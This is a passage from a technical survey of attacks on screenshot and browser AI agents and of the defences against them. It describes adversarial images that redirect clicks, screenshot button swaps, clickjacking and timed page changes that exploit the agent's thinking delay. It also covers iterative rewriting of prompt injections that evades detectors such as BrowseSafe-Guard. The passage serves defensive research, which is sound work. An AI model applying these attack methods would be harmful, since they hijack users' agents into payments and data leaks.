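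Navot used the method to make ordinary-looking advertisements attract clicks by changing only the advertisements' own pixels. A model that finds buttons in screenshots then located the search bar, the "Add to Cart" button and the other controls it could recognize inside the altered advertisement. The best example took about 20 minutes to make on a laptop. The same image worked on different pages and in different positions, but it failed at another screen resolution.

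The model was a small detector that Navot trained on about 60 screenshots from three shopping sites. It is far simpler than the models in current agents, and the paper includes no test of the images on any other model. The invisible advertisements are therefore much weaker evidence than the obvious fakes that fooled GPT-4o.

Ran and Zhao attacked larger grounding models in August 2026. They had full access to OS-Atlas and UGround, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and aimed the attack at the digits that the models write. To send a click to a chosen place, they raise the probability of each digit in that place's coordinates, and give the digits that move the click furthest the most weight. For one three-digit coordinate, the quantity to minimise is:

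```
loss = -(100 × log p1 + 10 × log p2 + 1 × log p3) / 111
```

Here `p1`, `p2` and `p3` are the probabilities that the model gives to the desired hundreds, tens and ones digits. An error in the hundreds digit counts 100 times as much as one in the ones digit because it moves the click 100 times as far. Without these weights, the rate at which the attack hit its chosen target fell from 44.9% to 35.2% on OS-Atlas and from 62.7% to 50.7% on UGround.

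A simpler method, moving the average of the model's likely digits towards the desired one, often fails because the model writes its most likely digit rather than the average. In the paper's example, the attacker wants a 5, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.48, 8 a probability of 0.16 and 9 a probability of 0.36. The average is exactly 5, but the model writes 1. Averaging works better when the attacker only wants the agent to miss. That version succeeded 75.1% of the time on OS-Atlas and 72.9% on UGround.

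In all these results, the attack could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a smaller sample with a limit of 4, it still hit its chosen target in 24.9% of cases on OS-Atlas and 34.7% on UGround. In one example, the attack moved a click from a shop's quantity field to its checkout button.

The attack transfers poorly to a model that the attacker can't inspect. Images made for OS-Atlas sent UGround's click to the chosen target 3.4% of the time, and images made for UGround did this to OS-Atlas 8.7% of the time. It was easier to make the other model miss, which happened 17.0% and 38.6% of the time, respectively. An attacker who faces a closed commercial model would probably do better with planted icons.

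Routine image processing also disrupts the attack. After JPEG compression or a slight blur, the models clicked the attacker's chosen target only 2.3% to 4.6% of the time. The same processing lowered their accuracy on unaltered screenshots by up to 5 percentage points. However, Ran and Zhao didn't test attacks designed to withstand the processing, and an attacker who expected compression could account for it when calculating the attack.

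The attack can also alter any pixel in the screenshot, while an advertiser controls only the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues' altered banner, described earlier, is closer to what an advertiser could do.

### Swapping buttons in the screenshot

An attacker who has compromised the agent's own software can alter the screenshot before it reaches the model, without knowing anything about the model. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack called ScreenSwap. They built a dashboard for a security team, with an "Acknowledge Alert" button for routine use and an "Admin: Reset Credentials" button for administrators. ScreenSwap exchanges the images of the two buttons in the screenshot but leaves the real screen unchanged. To acknowledge an alert, the model selects the position where that label appears in the screenshot, and the click opens the dialog for resetting credentials.

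The demonstration used a script in place of a model, clicking where a model would have clicked, so it didn't measure the attack's success rate or whether it transfers between models. The attack should still work on almost any model that reads screenshots, open or closed, because it depends on accurate grounding, and models that click more accurately press the wrong button more reliably.

An attacker who controls the harness can send any click without using the model, but swapping the screenshots makes the log look innocent, because the saved screenshot shows "Acknowledge Alert" at the point the model selected. Swapping could also be useful to an attacker who has compromised only the part that handles screenshots. A second screenshot, taken directly from the display by separate software, would reveal the swap.

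### Clickjacking

Clickjacking produces a similar mismatch without compromising the agent. The attacker puts an invisible or disguised layer over a real control, or an invisible real control over a decoy, so that a click meant for one thing activates another.

In the classic version, the attacker's page shows a "Play video" button underneath a transparent frame. The frame contains a page from a shop where the visitor is logged in, with the shop's "Confirm order" button exactly over "Play video". When the visitor tries to play the video, they click "Confirm order" instead, and the shop receives a genuine click from a logged-in customer. Many sites refuse to load in frames, but that doesn't help if, for example, an advertiser's script adds the layer to the page itself.

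An agent that works from screenshots fails the same way a person does. It sees a "Play video" button and gives the right coordinates, but the browser delivers the click to the transparent frame on top. Better grounding doesn't help, because the agent has already located the visible button correctly.

An agent that works from the DOM or the accessibility tree may find both buttons in its list, with nothing to show that one is transparent or which is on top. If the agent picks "Play video" by number and the harness simulates a mouse click at the middle of that element, the transparent frame still receives the click. The attack fails if the harness activates the element directly, because the click then goes to "Play video".

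A visual disguise can fool a screenshot agent without fooling a text agent. Suppose an attacker covers a "Delete account" button with a picture that reads "Continue" and lets clicks pass through. The screenshot agent reads "Continue" and clicks the hidden button. The text agent still has "Delete account" in its list of elements, so it may avoid the button. But a text agent can press a transparent button that no person could see, or rely on a false label that the attacker has put in the markup. Giving an agent both views helps only if the model or the harness detects that they conflict.

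The pop-up experiments show a milder version of this difference. Replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" in the picture reduced pop-up clicks on OSWorld by 26.8 percentage points for the screenshot agent, but by only 13.9 for the tagged one. Removing the text description, which only the tagged agent could read, reduced that agent's clicks by 23.7 points.

### Checking the click before it happens

Liu and colleagues propose a guard that runs outside the agent and examines each click before the harness carries it out. It receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the model's stated reason for clicking, and makes two separate checks:

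- It cuts out a small square around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls.
- It compares the model's stated reason with stored descriptions of permitted and restricted actions.

The guard blocks the click if either check finds a closer match on the restricted side. If the model's stated reason is to acknowledge an alert but its coordinates fall on the credentials button, only the picture check fails. Against ScreenSwap, the guard has to take its own screenshot, because the agent's altered one would show a harmless button at those coordinates.

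The researchers tested the guard on 260 screenshots from *ScreenSpot-Pro*, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. One version judged clicks from the picture and used the text only to block additional clicks. It stopped 87.4% of the wrong clicks, compared with 83.1% for a version that used the picture alone. Both versions let through 88.8% of the correct clicks. If false alarms were independent, an agent making ten correct clicks would finish without an interruption only about 30% of the time.

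The text check did best in a test with 20 invented cases, in which identical grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm" served both safe and dangerous purposes. It classified all 20 correctly, while the picture check caught none of the dangerous ones. But the reasons given for the dangerous clicks were explicit, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server". An agent under a confusion attack wouldn't write that, because it mistakes the harmful action for what the user asked for.

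The picture check is similarly limited because it recognises controls that look restricted. In 13 scenarios adapted from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use, the guard blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. According to the researchers, only one of the seven was a real mismatch between intention and target, in which the agent pressed "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". The guard blocked the other six harmful clicks because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

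On the shop page, the guard would probably let the agent click the advertisement's "Buy now", because the button looks like any other "Buy now" and the stated reason is to buy the shoes. Even comparing the button with the stated reason would reveal no mismatch. That comparison can catch bad aim, as when an agent says "Buy now" and hits "Delete", but not a lookalike that the agent clicks accurately. To catch the lookalike, the harness would need to know who supplied the button or where it leads, and a picture doesn't contain that information.

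The guard adds only about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor, but somebody has to maintain its stored examples. The examples have to suit the programs that the agent uses, and adding more can make the guard worse. In the OS-Harm scenarios, increasing the stored descriptions from 20 to 40 reduced the share of safe clicks the guard allowed from 67% to 50%, even with the better of two matching methods. When the examples came from a different benchmark, the text check blocked every safe instruction.

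## When the page changes between the look and the click

An agent can find the right button and still press something else, because the page can change while the model is thinking. Suppose an agent that works from screenshots is buying the trail shoes on the shop page:

```
0.0 s  the harness takes a screenshot; the shoes' "Buy now" is at (310, 420)
0.1 s  the model starts working out its next action
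2.5 s  a notice above the shoes closes, and everything below it moves up
4.0 s  the harness clicks (310, 420), where the advertisement's "Buy now" now is
```

The model read the page correctly and gave the right coordinates, but the page changed before the harness clicked, so the model's belief about what was at that position was no longer true. If an attacker arranged the change, this is a confusion attack, because the agent was still trying to buy the shoes. A person would probably have seen the button move, but the agent sees nothing between one screenshot and the next.

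The four seconds in between are called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, a term from operating systems. A privileged program might check that a user is allowed to read the file at a certain path, then open whatever is at that path. If an attacker swaps the file between those two steps, the program opens a different one. Jiang and colleagues describe two standard remedies, both of which have counterparts in a browser. The program can get a direct reference to the file early on and stop relying on the path, or the operating system can check and open the file in a single operation.

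### Random changes and timed ones

If a page changes at random, at an average rate of r times per second, the chance of at least one change during a gap of d seconds is:

```
1 − exp(−r × d)
```

If a page changes once every 20 seconds on average, r is 0.05, and the chance that it changes during a four-second gap is about 18%. If the harness could look again and click within 0.02 seconds, the chance would be about 0.1%. Over a task with 20 clicks, the chance of a change during at least one gap is about 98% with four-second gaps and 2% with 0.02-second gaps.

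Most of these changes are harmless. If only one in 50 moves the agent's target, the chance of a misplaced click after four seconds is about 0.4%.

The formula assumes that the timing of page changes is independent of the agent, but an attacker with a script on the page can choose the timing. Agents usually take a screenshot soon after a page loads, so the script can wait briefly and then make its change. If the model always takes at least three seconds to answer, a change one second after the screenshot will always fall between the screenshot and the click, even on a page that otherwise never changes.

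An attacker who controls the whole page could use a decoy button from the start, as in the previous section. Changing the page only after the agent has looked at it has the advantage that the screenshot shows a harmless page. A second model that checks the screenshot will find nothing wrong, and neither will someone who reads the log afterwards.

### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues start with an ordinary example from the Forbes home page, where a late-loading advertisement can cover the spot an agent is about to click. To test such changes, they built DynWeb, a benchmark with nine artificial pages that change on fixed schedules and five tasks on real sites. They assume an attacker who controls a site the agent visits but can't tamper with the agent, and who must keep the page working normally for people.

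They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases:

| What changes | Artificial pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link, a carousel moves on, an advertisement takes an item's place | Carousels on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises, a share price falls, an item sells out, an auction passes the user's limit | Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, a shared Google Sheet | 10 of 10 |
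| Time limit | A one-time password or a CAPTCHA expires | None | 10 of 10 |

Whether an agent withstands layout changes depends more on how it clicks than on how it reads the page. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use withstood them because they select an element instead of a position. If the element moves, they still click it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails. Midscene also reads the page's structure, but it clicks on coordinates and failed in every case.

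Selecting an element is like holding on to a file instead of its path. It stops an attacker from redirecting the click by moving elements around. But an attacker who controls the page can also keep the element and change what it does, for instance by giving a link a new address. DynWeb's layout cases don't include such changes, so the three agents' results don't show that they would withstand them.

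Selecting an element doesn't help with changed data either, because the right button is still there. In the ticket case, the user is willing to pay up to $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent gets no second chance to notice. The same thing could happen in the kettle plan, where the agent checks the price before checkout.

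These results show that the agents had no protection against such changes, but they don't show how often the agents would fail in normal use. Some of the failures are also minor. Reporting a Bitcoin price a few seconds late does little harm. When a one-time password expires, the site rejects it and the agent has to start again. A slow agent could repeat this indefinitely, which would block the user's task but wouldn't lead the agent to do anything else for the attacker.

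### Attacks on desktop agents

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the time from screenshot to action for an agent that controls a whole desktop. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through ten OSWorld tasks on an Ubuntu virtual machine. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Xu then tested several attacks that changed the screen one second after the screenshot. One opened a window that covered the entire screen. Another prepared a hidden window and raised it over a shop's "Place Order" button. A third switched on a transparent layer inside the shop's page, which caught the click and sent the order form to the attacker. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each attack worked.

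| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen window | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100 | 57.8 | 0 |
| Transparent layer in the page | 100 | 91.1 | 100 |

The hidden window captured none of Qwen's clicks because they landed 5 to 20 pixels below its edge. Xu had positioned the window for Claude's usual click, so the result doesn't show that Qwen noticed it. An attacker who expected Qwen could move the window to where Qwen clicks. Smaller warnings, in a corner or in the centre of the screen, never captured Claude's click.

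These tests assume an unusually powerful attacker who already has a program running in the user's desktop session. Such a program could probably read the user's files directly, so the window attacks may add little to what it can already do. The experiment also started the attacker's timer at the moment of the screenshot, but a real attacker would have to detect or guess that moment.

The transparent layer is more relevant to browser agents because an advertiser's script in the shop's page could add one without any malware on the user's computer.

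### Nothing for a filter to find

In all of these attacks, the model receives an accurate view of a harmless page, which contains no planted instructions for a filter to remove or a trained model to ignore. The attacker's pop-up may contain text, but it appears after the model has read the page. Xu argues that no prompt-level defence can address this, because the agent reasons correctly and the attack only affects what happens next.

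Jiang and colleagues told one agent in its system prompt to be careful about page updates, but the warning didn't give it another look at the page before it clicked. The agent still failed in all three categories at the same rate as before.

A more capable model would probably make the same mistake unless it also answered much faster, so the age of the models matters less here than in the phishing and pop-up experiments, where a newer model might detect the trick.

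### Looking again just before the click

Since the model can't see the change, Jiang and colleagues have the harness look for it:

1. When the agent observes the page, the harness starts two monitors in the browser. One records changes to the DOM, such as new elements, altered text and disabled buttons. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. Both monitors keep running while the model thinks.
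3. Immediately before the action, the harness checks what they have recorded.
4. If they have recorded nothing, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added these monitors to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent, which had failed all 14 cases. The agent then passed every case in all ten runs. The monitors added less than 0.05 seconds to each turn, while the model's own processing typically took 5 to 15 seconds.

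A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. To see whether an attacker could hit it, Jiang and colleagues modelled the model's thinking time as equally likely to be any length between a and b seconds. If the remaining gap lasts w seconds and is shorter than that range, the attacker's best chance is:

```
w / (b − a)
```

With thinking times between 10 and 15 seconds, this comes to 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attack succeeded only twice in 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds, and three times in 1,000 when the delay was random. Thinking times may have varied more than the formula assumes.

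The formula also shows that the protection comes partly from the short gap and partly from the attacker's inability to predict how long the model will take. If an agent always took exactly ten seconds, a well-timed change could hit even a very short gap. An attacker with a busy site also gets many attempts. At a success rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, 10,000 visits by agents would give 20 to 30 successes, although many of the failed attempts would alert users.

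The main drawback is false alarms. If a page changes at random, on average once every 20 seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to choose an action would have to stop on about 39% of its turns if every change triggered an alert. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving content will cause unnecessary alerts, but they didn't measure how many. The harness could give the agent a fresh view of the page instead of alerting the user, but then a carousel that moves every five seconds might keep the agent from ever acting.

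Their monitors also cover only frames from the page's own origin, so they would not record a change inside the payment company's frame, where the card form is.

Xu's defence compares screenshots instead. Just before the click, it takes a new screenshot and checks a 160-pixel square around the target for changes, then the rest of the screen. It also looks for new windows with words such as "alert" in their titles. This takes less than 0.1 seconds. The defence stopped every window attack on Claude in 180 trials and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker.

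However, those 30 trials took place on a quiet desktop. The defence stops the agent if changes outside the square around the target cover more than 0.2% of the screen. That is about 4,100 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen, and a common 300 × 250 advertisement has 75,000. One rotating advertisement could trigger the defence repeatedly, so it would probably need different limits for ordinary shopping sites.

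It also missed the transparent layer in 44 of 45 trials, because the two screenshots looked the same. An unrelated animation triggered the one alarm. Xu suggests also checking the DOM, which might reveal the layer, but didn't test this.

### A trap that was there from the start

Comparing the page when the agent looks with the page when it clicks can't detect a trap that was already there at the look. Jones and colleagues demonstrated such a trap in July 2025 against Operator, then OpenAI's browser agent. They built a blog page and lined up its "Enter the blog" button with a hidden form from another site. Submitting the form made a simulated payment.

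The user asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator pressed the only button it could see and submitted the payment form in the user's logged-in session, without asking for confirmation. The researchers give no success rate. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations.

The attack Jones and colleagues describe is ordinary clickjacking, because the form was already lined up with the button when Operator viewed the page. They attribute the failure to a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, since Operator planned its click from a static view of a page that could have changed, but the attack doesn't depend on a change. A harness that only checked whether the page had changed since that view would have let the click through. Stopping the attack requires checking which element will receive the click and comparing it with the agent's intended target.

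### Checking and clicking in one step

The browser is well placed to make this comparison because it determines which element receives a click. A harness outside the browser sends the check and the click as separate commands, so the page can change between them. The browser can close that gap by comparing the target and delivering the click in a single task. A page's scripts and clicks are generally processed one at a time on the same thread, so no script on that page can run between the two steps.

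Jiang and colleagues propose two ways for browsers to support agents. A browser could briefly freeze a small part of the page, such as the area around a button, while the agent acts on it. Or it could accept a conditional click, where the agent sends along the facts that it is relying on. An invented example for the kettle might look like this:

```
click    the "Buy now" button
only if  it is the same element as before
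         it is in the same place, with nothing on top of it
         the price still says "£38"
```

If any condition fails, the browser refuses the click and prompts the agent to look at the page again. This is the counterpart of checking and opening a file in a single step.

Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, contains something similar for agents built into the browser. Each action can carry a description of the target as the agent last observed it. The controller runs a check immediately before the action and cancels it if the check fails. The code has separate errors for targets that have disappeared, changed, or been covered by another element. Debian's August 2025 copy of Chromium's *page_tool.h* already includes a time-of-use check, so work on this began before the DynWeb paper.

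According to a comment in Chromium's code, the check is impossible without an earlier observation to compare with, and the developers still have to decide what to do in that case. Chromium also waits for a page to settle after an action before the agent looks again. This should prevent many accidents with late-loading advertisements, but an attacker's script can wait longer. The code doesn't show how well these measures work in practice, and agents that control the browser from outside may not benefit from them.

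Comparing the target alone also doesn't solve the ticket problem, because the button stays the same while the price next to it rises. The conditional click above would catch the new price only because its conditions include the price. Somebody has to decide which facts each action depends on. For an agent with a written plan, the harness could take those facts from the plan's conditions, such as the £40 limit for the kettle.

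Asking the user for approval can make the gap much longer. If the user takes 30 seconds to answer, the chance of a random change at the earlier rate rises to about 78%, and an attacker has far more time to act. So the check has to come after the approval. Chromium has a specific error for logins where the page changes after the user has been asked to choose a password but before the browser fills it in.

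Even a perfect joint check confirms only that the page still matches what the agent saw, so it can't catch a price that was false from the start.

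## Defences against injected instructions and what they leave open

Much of the work on protecting browser agents aims to stop planted instructions. A harness can search each page for them, a developer can train the model to ignore them, or a designer can keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. The fake cookie notice in the kettle shop's advertisement is a good test of all these defences because it contains no instruction, yet it misleads an agent that is doing what its user asked.

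### Searching the page for instructions

A detector is a model that checks each page for injections before the agent reads it, so that the harness can withhold any page it flags. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) describes a detector that Perplexity, the company behind Comet, developed with Purdue University. The team generated 14,719 realistic pages and added harmless elements that resembled attacks, so that a detector couldn't succeed by spotting suspicious words. Their fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 90.4%. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-5 scored 85.5%, and PromptGuard-2, an open detector built for this purpose, scored only 36.0%.

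Those injections were synthetic. The follow-up, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), took most of its injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers asked three models, twice each, whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. Only 5.3% of about 1.1 million pages passed. The benchmark has 38,675 attacked pages, each with a clean copy that differs only in the injection.

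The table shows how some of the detectors performed on the HTML versions, in percent. The share of missed attacks is calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20 | 4.0 |
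| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 | 66.9 |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on the paired pages. The others are general models that received only a prompt. Training minimised this quantity for each pair:

```
loss = ½ × (error on attacked page + error on clean page)
       + λ × softplus(m − s1 + s0)
```

`s1` is the detector's score for the attacked page and `s0` is its score for the clean copy. Softplus is a smooth version of "the larger of zero and the input", so the second line stays large until the attacked page outscores its copy by about `m`. The constant λ sets the weight of that line. The detector therefore learns to respond to what the injected text adds and to ignore the rest of the page, including ordinary commands such as button labels and help text.

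Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a task. If false alarms are independent, an agent that opens 20 clean pages has about a 24% chance of at least one when the detector reads HTML. The chance rises to about 70% when the detector reads accessibility trees, because it then flags 5.8% of clean pages. The test also favours BrowseSafe-Guard because the model was trained on 29,500 pairs built in the same way as the test pairs. The collection started from pages that an existing classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged, so it contains no injections that both missed.

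A convincing fake cookie notice has the same wording as a real one, which a detector has to let through. Only the link's destination shows that it is fake. Detectors can cover some false statements, though. The prompt that Chen and colleagues gave the general models also covers text that directs data to a lookalike domain, and one of its examples merely says that customer service updates go to a certain address, without telling anyone to do anything. But 96% of the benchmark's injections are explicitly worded, so high scores on it are little evidence of how well a detector handles subtle falsehoods.

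### Training the model to ignore them

Developers also train the agent's own model to resist injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and tool results, and that Anthropic combines reinforcement learning against injections with detection and response.

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models a user's task along with pages containing injections, and separately asked each model only to classify the pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection in the classification test. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. The researchers counted even partial compliance, such as adopting a tone the injection asked for, and they prompted the agents not to pause for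 confirmation.

Far fewer injections achieved the attacker's whole aim. In a stricter test with seven models and 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. Chen and colleagues then let an attacker revise them:

1. A program runs the agent on the attacked page in a sandbox and checks whether the attack reached its goal.
2. If it failed, a model reviews what the agent did and works out why.
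3. Another model rewrites the injection, changing its wording, format or position but not the rest of the page.
4. The sandbox resets and the agent tries the same task again, up to 64 times in all.

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, for five of the seven models. The last two columns separate attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to change something in an application, for instance by sending a message.

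| Model | Original injection | After revision | Answer changed | Application changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

A criminal can't rewind a victim's agent 64 times, but can practise on a copy of the same product, much as Guardio refined a phishing page until Comet accepted it. The seven models tested didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the newest models may do better.

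Putting BrowseSafe-Guard in front of the agent helped less than its detection scores suggest. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it cut the attack success rate after 64 attempts only from 93.6% to 84.2%, because the attacker learned to write text that the detector passed. It also blocked some clean pages, which lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 97.9% to 91.2%. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed an application, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user would have little reason to suspect anything.

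*ANGLER* tested an adaptive attacker on eight agents and nine simulated websites. The attacker first tries each type of attack on each kind of task, then revises the attempts that came closest to working. This raised the success rate from 15.2% to 20.4%. That is much lower than most of the figures above, partly because Chen and colleagues count a task as lost if any one of 64 attempts succeeds. *ANGLER* also counts an attack as successful only if it changes the website and the change remains when the agent stops, except for attacks that only need the agent to end on a certain page. One of its five attack types adds text to the user's own request, which a web page can't do, so 20.4% isn't purely a rate for malicious pages.

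The attacks also reduced the share of user tasks the agents completed, from 61.9% to 44.4%. A pop-up or advertisement that only led an agent into a dead end could contribute to that drop without counting as a successful attack.

Training against injection teaches a model to stay on the user's task, but an agent that presses the fake "Reject all" button is still doing that task. Some general wariness may still carry over to confusion attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the seven models to inject, and it also gave away the fewest passwords in the main test of Ahmed and colleagues' phishing benchmark. But it still leaked data in about a fifth of the phishing runs in that test, and one model is weak evidence for a general link. The last two columns of the table also show that Sonnet 5 resisted injection far better when the attack needed a visible action than when it only had to alter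 an answer. If an out-of-place action is what alerts the model, confusion attacks have an advantage, because the actions they require look like ordinary steps in the task.

### Hiding what the site can't vouch for

Instead of teaching a model to resist untrusted text, a harness can keep the text out of its input. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) do this before the page is drawn:

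1. The site's owner labels the parts of the page that the owner can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and advertisements.
2. The harness replaces each of these with a numbered placeholder, which may say what kind of content it hides.
3. The agent works with the rest of the page as usual.
4. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it sends a question to a separate model and specifies the type of answer it wants: true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one item from a fixed list.
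5. The separate model reads the hidden text, and the harness passes on its answer only if it has the right type.

An instruction to open another site doesn't fit into a date or a number, so it can't reach the agent. In tests on ten purpose-built sites, three agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. The median cost per task rose by 5% to 84%, although about 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to process. In a separate test, none of the planted injections succeeded.

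Masking also removes decoys, so this injection defence gives some protection against confusion attacks. If the shop has labelled its advertising slots, the harness removes everything in them, including the fake cookie notice in the banner and the advertisement's "Buy now" on the shoe page. It does this whether the advertisement contains an instruction, a lie or neither.

Restricting the type of an answer keeps instructions out but does not make the answer true. Suppose the kettle's price comes from an outside seller's listing, which the harness hides. The agent requests the price, and the separate model reads a planted figure and returns 38. The agent accepts this because it is a valid number, and buys a kettle that costs £90. The same problem applies to whether the kettle is in stock, or to a star rating taken from fake reviews.

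Masking also assumes that the site's owner is honest, so it does not cover fake shops. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using it only on a list of trusted domains, with weaker defences elsewhere. Masking would not help an agent logged in to the attacker's account on a genuine site either, because the account page is the site's own content.

Masking depends on the labels that mark untrusted regions of a page. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover all the untrusted regions of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. If a site's owner adds no labels, a language model can infer them from the page's structure with the text removed. Iqbal objects that owners can't label everything, because outside scripts keep changing the page while it runs. He also points out that a single wrong label raised the success rate of injections against masking from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a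 prompt-based defence.

### Judging each button by its surroundings

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) requires no labels from the owner. For each task, its system limits what the agent may read and which elements the agent may use. The system relies on the DOM's tree structure, in which a chain of elements leads from the top of the page down to each button.

Suppose a review on the kettle page contains an instruction for the agent to change the user's password. A model called the action gate determines whether to disable the "Account settings" button. It receives only the user's task, the button's text and the chain above it. The review isn't on that chain, so it can't influence the decision. The gate disables the button because buying a kettle doesn't require it.

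A second process labels content by who supplied it: the site's developer, its users, a hosted seller or an outside party. It starts at the top of the page and hides everything below the element it is labelling, so a heading such as "Reviews" determines the label before the labelling model reads any reviews. Nothing inside a region can have a more trusted label than the region. A separate model, which receives only the task, decides which of the four kinds of content the agent needs. The harness then removes the rest, makes necessary but untrusted content read-only, and blocks any action on an element the agent isn't allowed to use.

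This defence cut the average success rate of three types of attack on simulated sites from 85.5% to 0.7%. With no attacker present, it also lowered task completion from 29.9% to 26.6%, so the agent completed about 11% fewer tasks.

The action gate is much less useful against a decoy. In the password attack, the gate can separate the planted text from the button it tells the agent to press because they are in different places. A fake button is both the lure and the target. Villa and colleagues sampled more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on real sites and found that only 1.2% lay on the chain to something the agent could use. But an attacker chooses where to put the text, and text on a fake button always lies on the chain to that button. If a user wants to buy shoes, the gate would probably approve a click on an advertisement's "Buy now" button.

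The origin labels can still help if the advertisement sits inside an element that the site's developer named "ad-slot", because the system can then label the whole slot as outside content and remove it. If a script has written the button straight into the product area, the system may have no such clue. Villa and colleagues also leave out fake reviews that sway a purchase, which they regard as a problem for the site's moderators. Their system covers only text, so it doesn't protect an agent that also works from screenshots.

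### Reviewing actions without the page

Google's design for the agent in Chrome adds a critic, which Nikolić and colleagues describe as a trusted model that is isolated from web content and vets each action. The critic works alongside the origin sets that limit which sites the agent can use.

The isolation makes it hard for planted text to mislead the critic. If an agent asked to sign up for a newsletter proposes to message every contact, the critic can compare that action with the request and reject it, however persuasive the page was.

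For the same reason, the critic can't correct an agent's false belief about the page. If the agent proposes to close a cookie notice or buy the trail shoes, the action fits the request, and the critic would have to see the page to find out that the button belongs to an advertiser. It could still catch the mistake if the harness gave it the click's destination, because an unfamiliar domain would be out of place in a purchase from a named shop. Its ability to stop confusion attacks therefore depends on what each action's description contains and whether the browser or the misled agent supplies it.

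### Planning without looking

The strictest of these designs is the isolated planner in CaMeL-NOVA, Foerster and colleagues' system. The planner writes plans like the invented kettle plan from the user's request alone, and a second model only answers questions about the screen.

To cope with pages it will never see, the planner writes most steps in three parts:

1. **Observe.** The program asks the second model to describe the screen.
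2. **Verify.** A language model with a fixed prompt compares the description with what the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The program follows the branch written for that answer, and may ask the second model for the position of a button before clicking it.

This structure made a large difference. On 60 tasks, the best of three plans solved 35 with it and 11 without it.

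Isolation keeps injected actions out of the program, but it also prevents the agent from revising its plan or doing tasks whose steps are in untrusted content, such as "follow the instructions in this email".

The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working normally with a limit of 15 steps, had solved 109 of the tasks that the benchmark can check automatically. With the isolated planner, at least one of five plans solved 62 of those 109 tasks (57%), while a single plan solved 31 (28%). A user gets the higher figure only if there is a way to tell which of the five plans will work. Claude would probably fail some of the 109 on a second try, so the comparison somewhat overstates the performance lost to isolation.

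The paper also reports a gain of up to 19% for small open models, which likewise depends on extra tries. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 60 of 339 tasks by itself. With the isolated planner, it solved 51 with one plan and 77 with the best of three.

The planner's quality mattered more than that of the model that interpreted the screen. Three very different screen models solved between 39 and 41 of 60 tasks within five plans, while nine planners scored between 4 and 12 out of 17. The best planner was GPT-5, from 2025, so a newer one might do better. Isolation used 1.9 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) as the unprotected agent.

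### Misleading the model that looks

An attacker who cannot reach the planner can still deceive the model that describes the screen. Foerster and colleagues built two such attacks, both branch steering as defined earlier, and tested two checks against them.

The first attack, a fake cookie notice, was tested in two common kinds of advertising banner. One is a simple banner, for which the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link. The other lets the advertiser supply its own HTML, which gives it much more control over the DOM's contents. With no extra checks, the attack sent the agent to the attacker's page.

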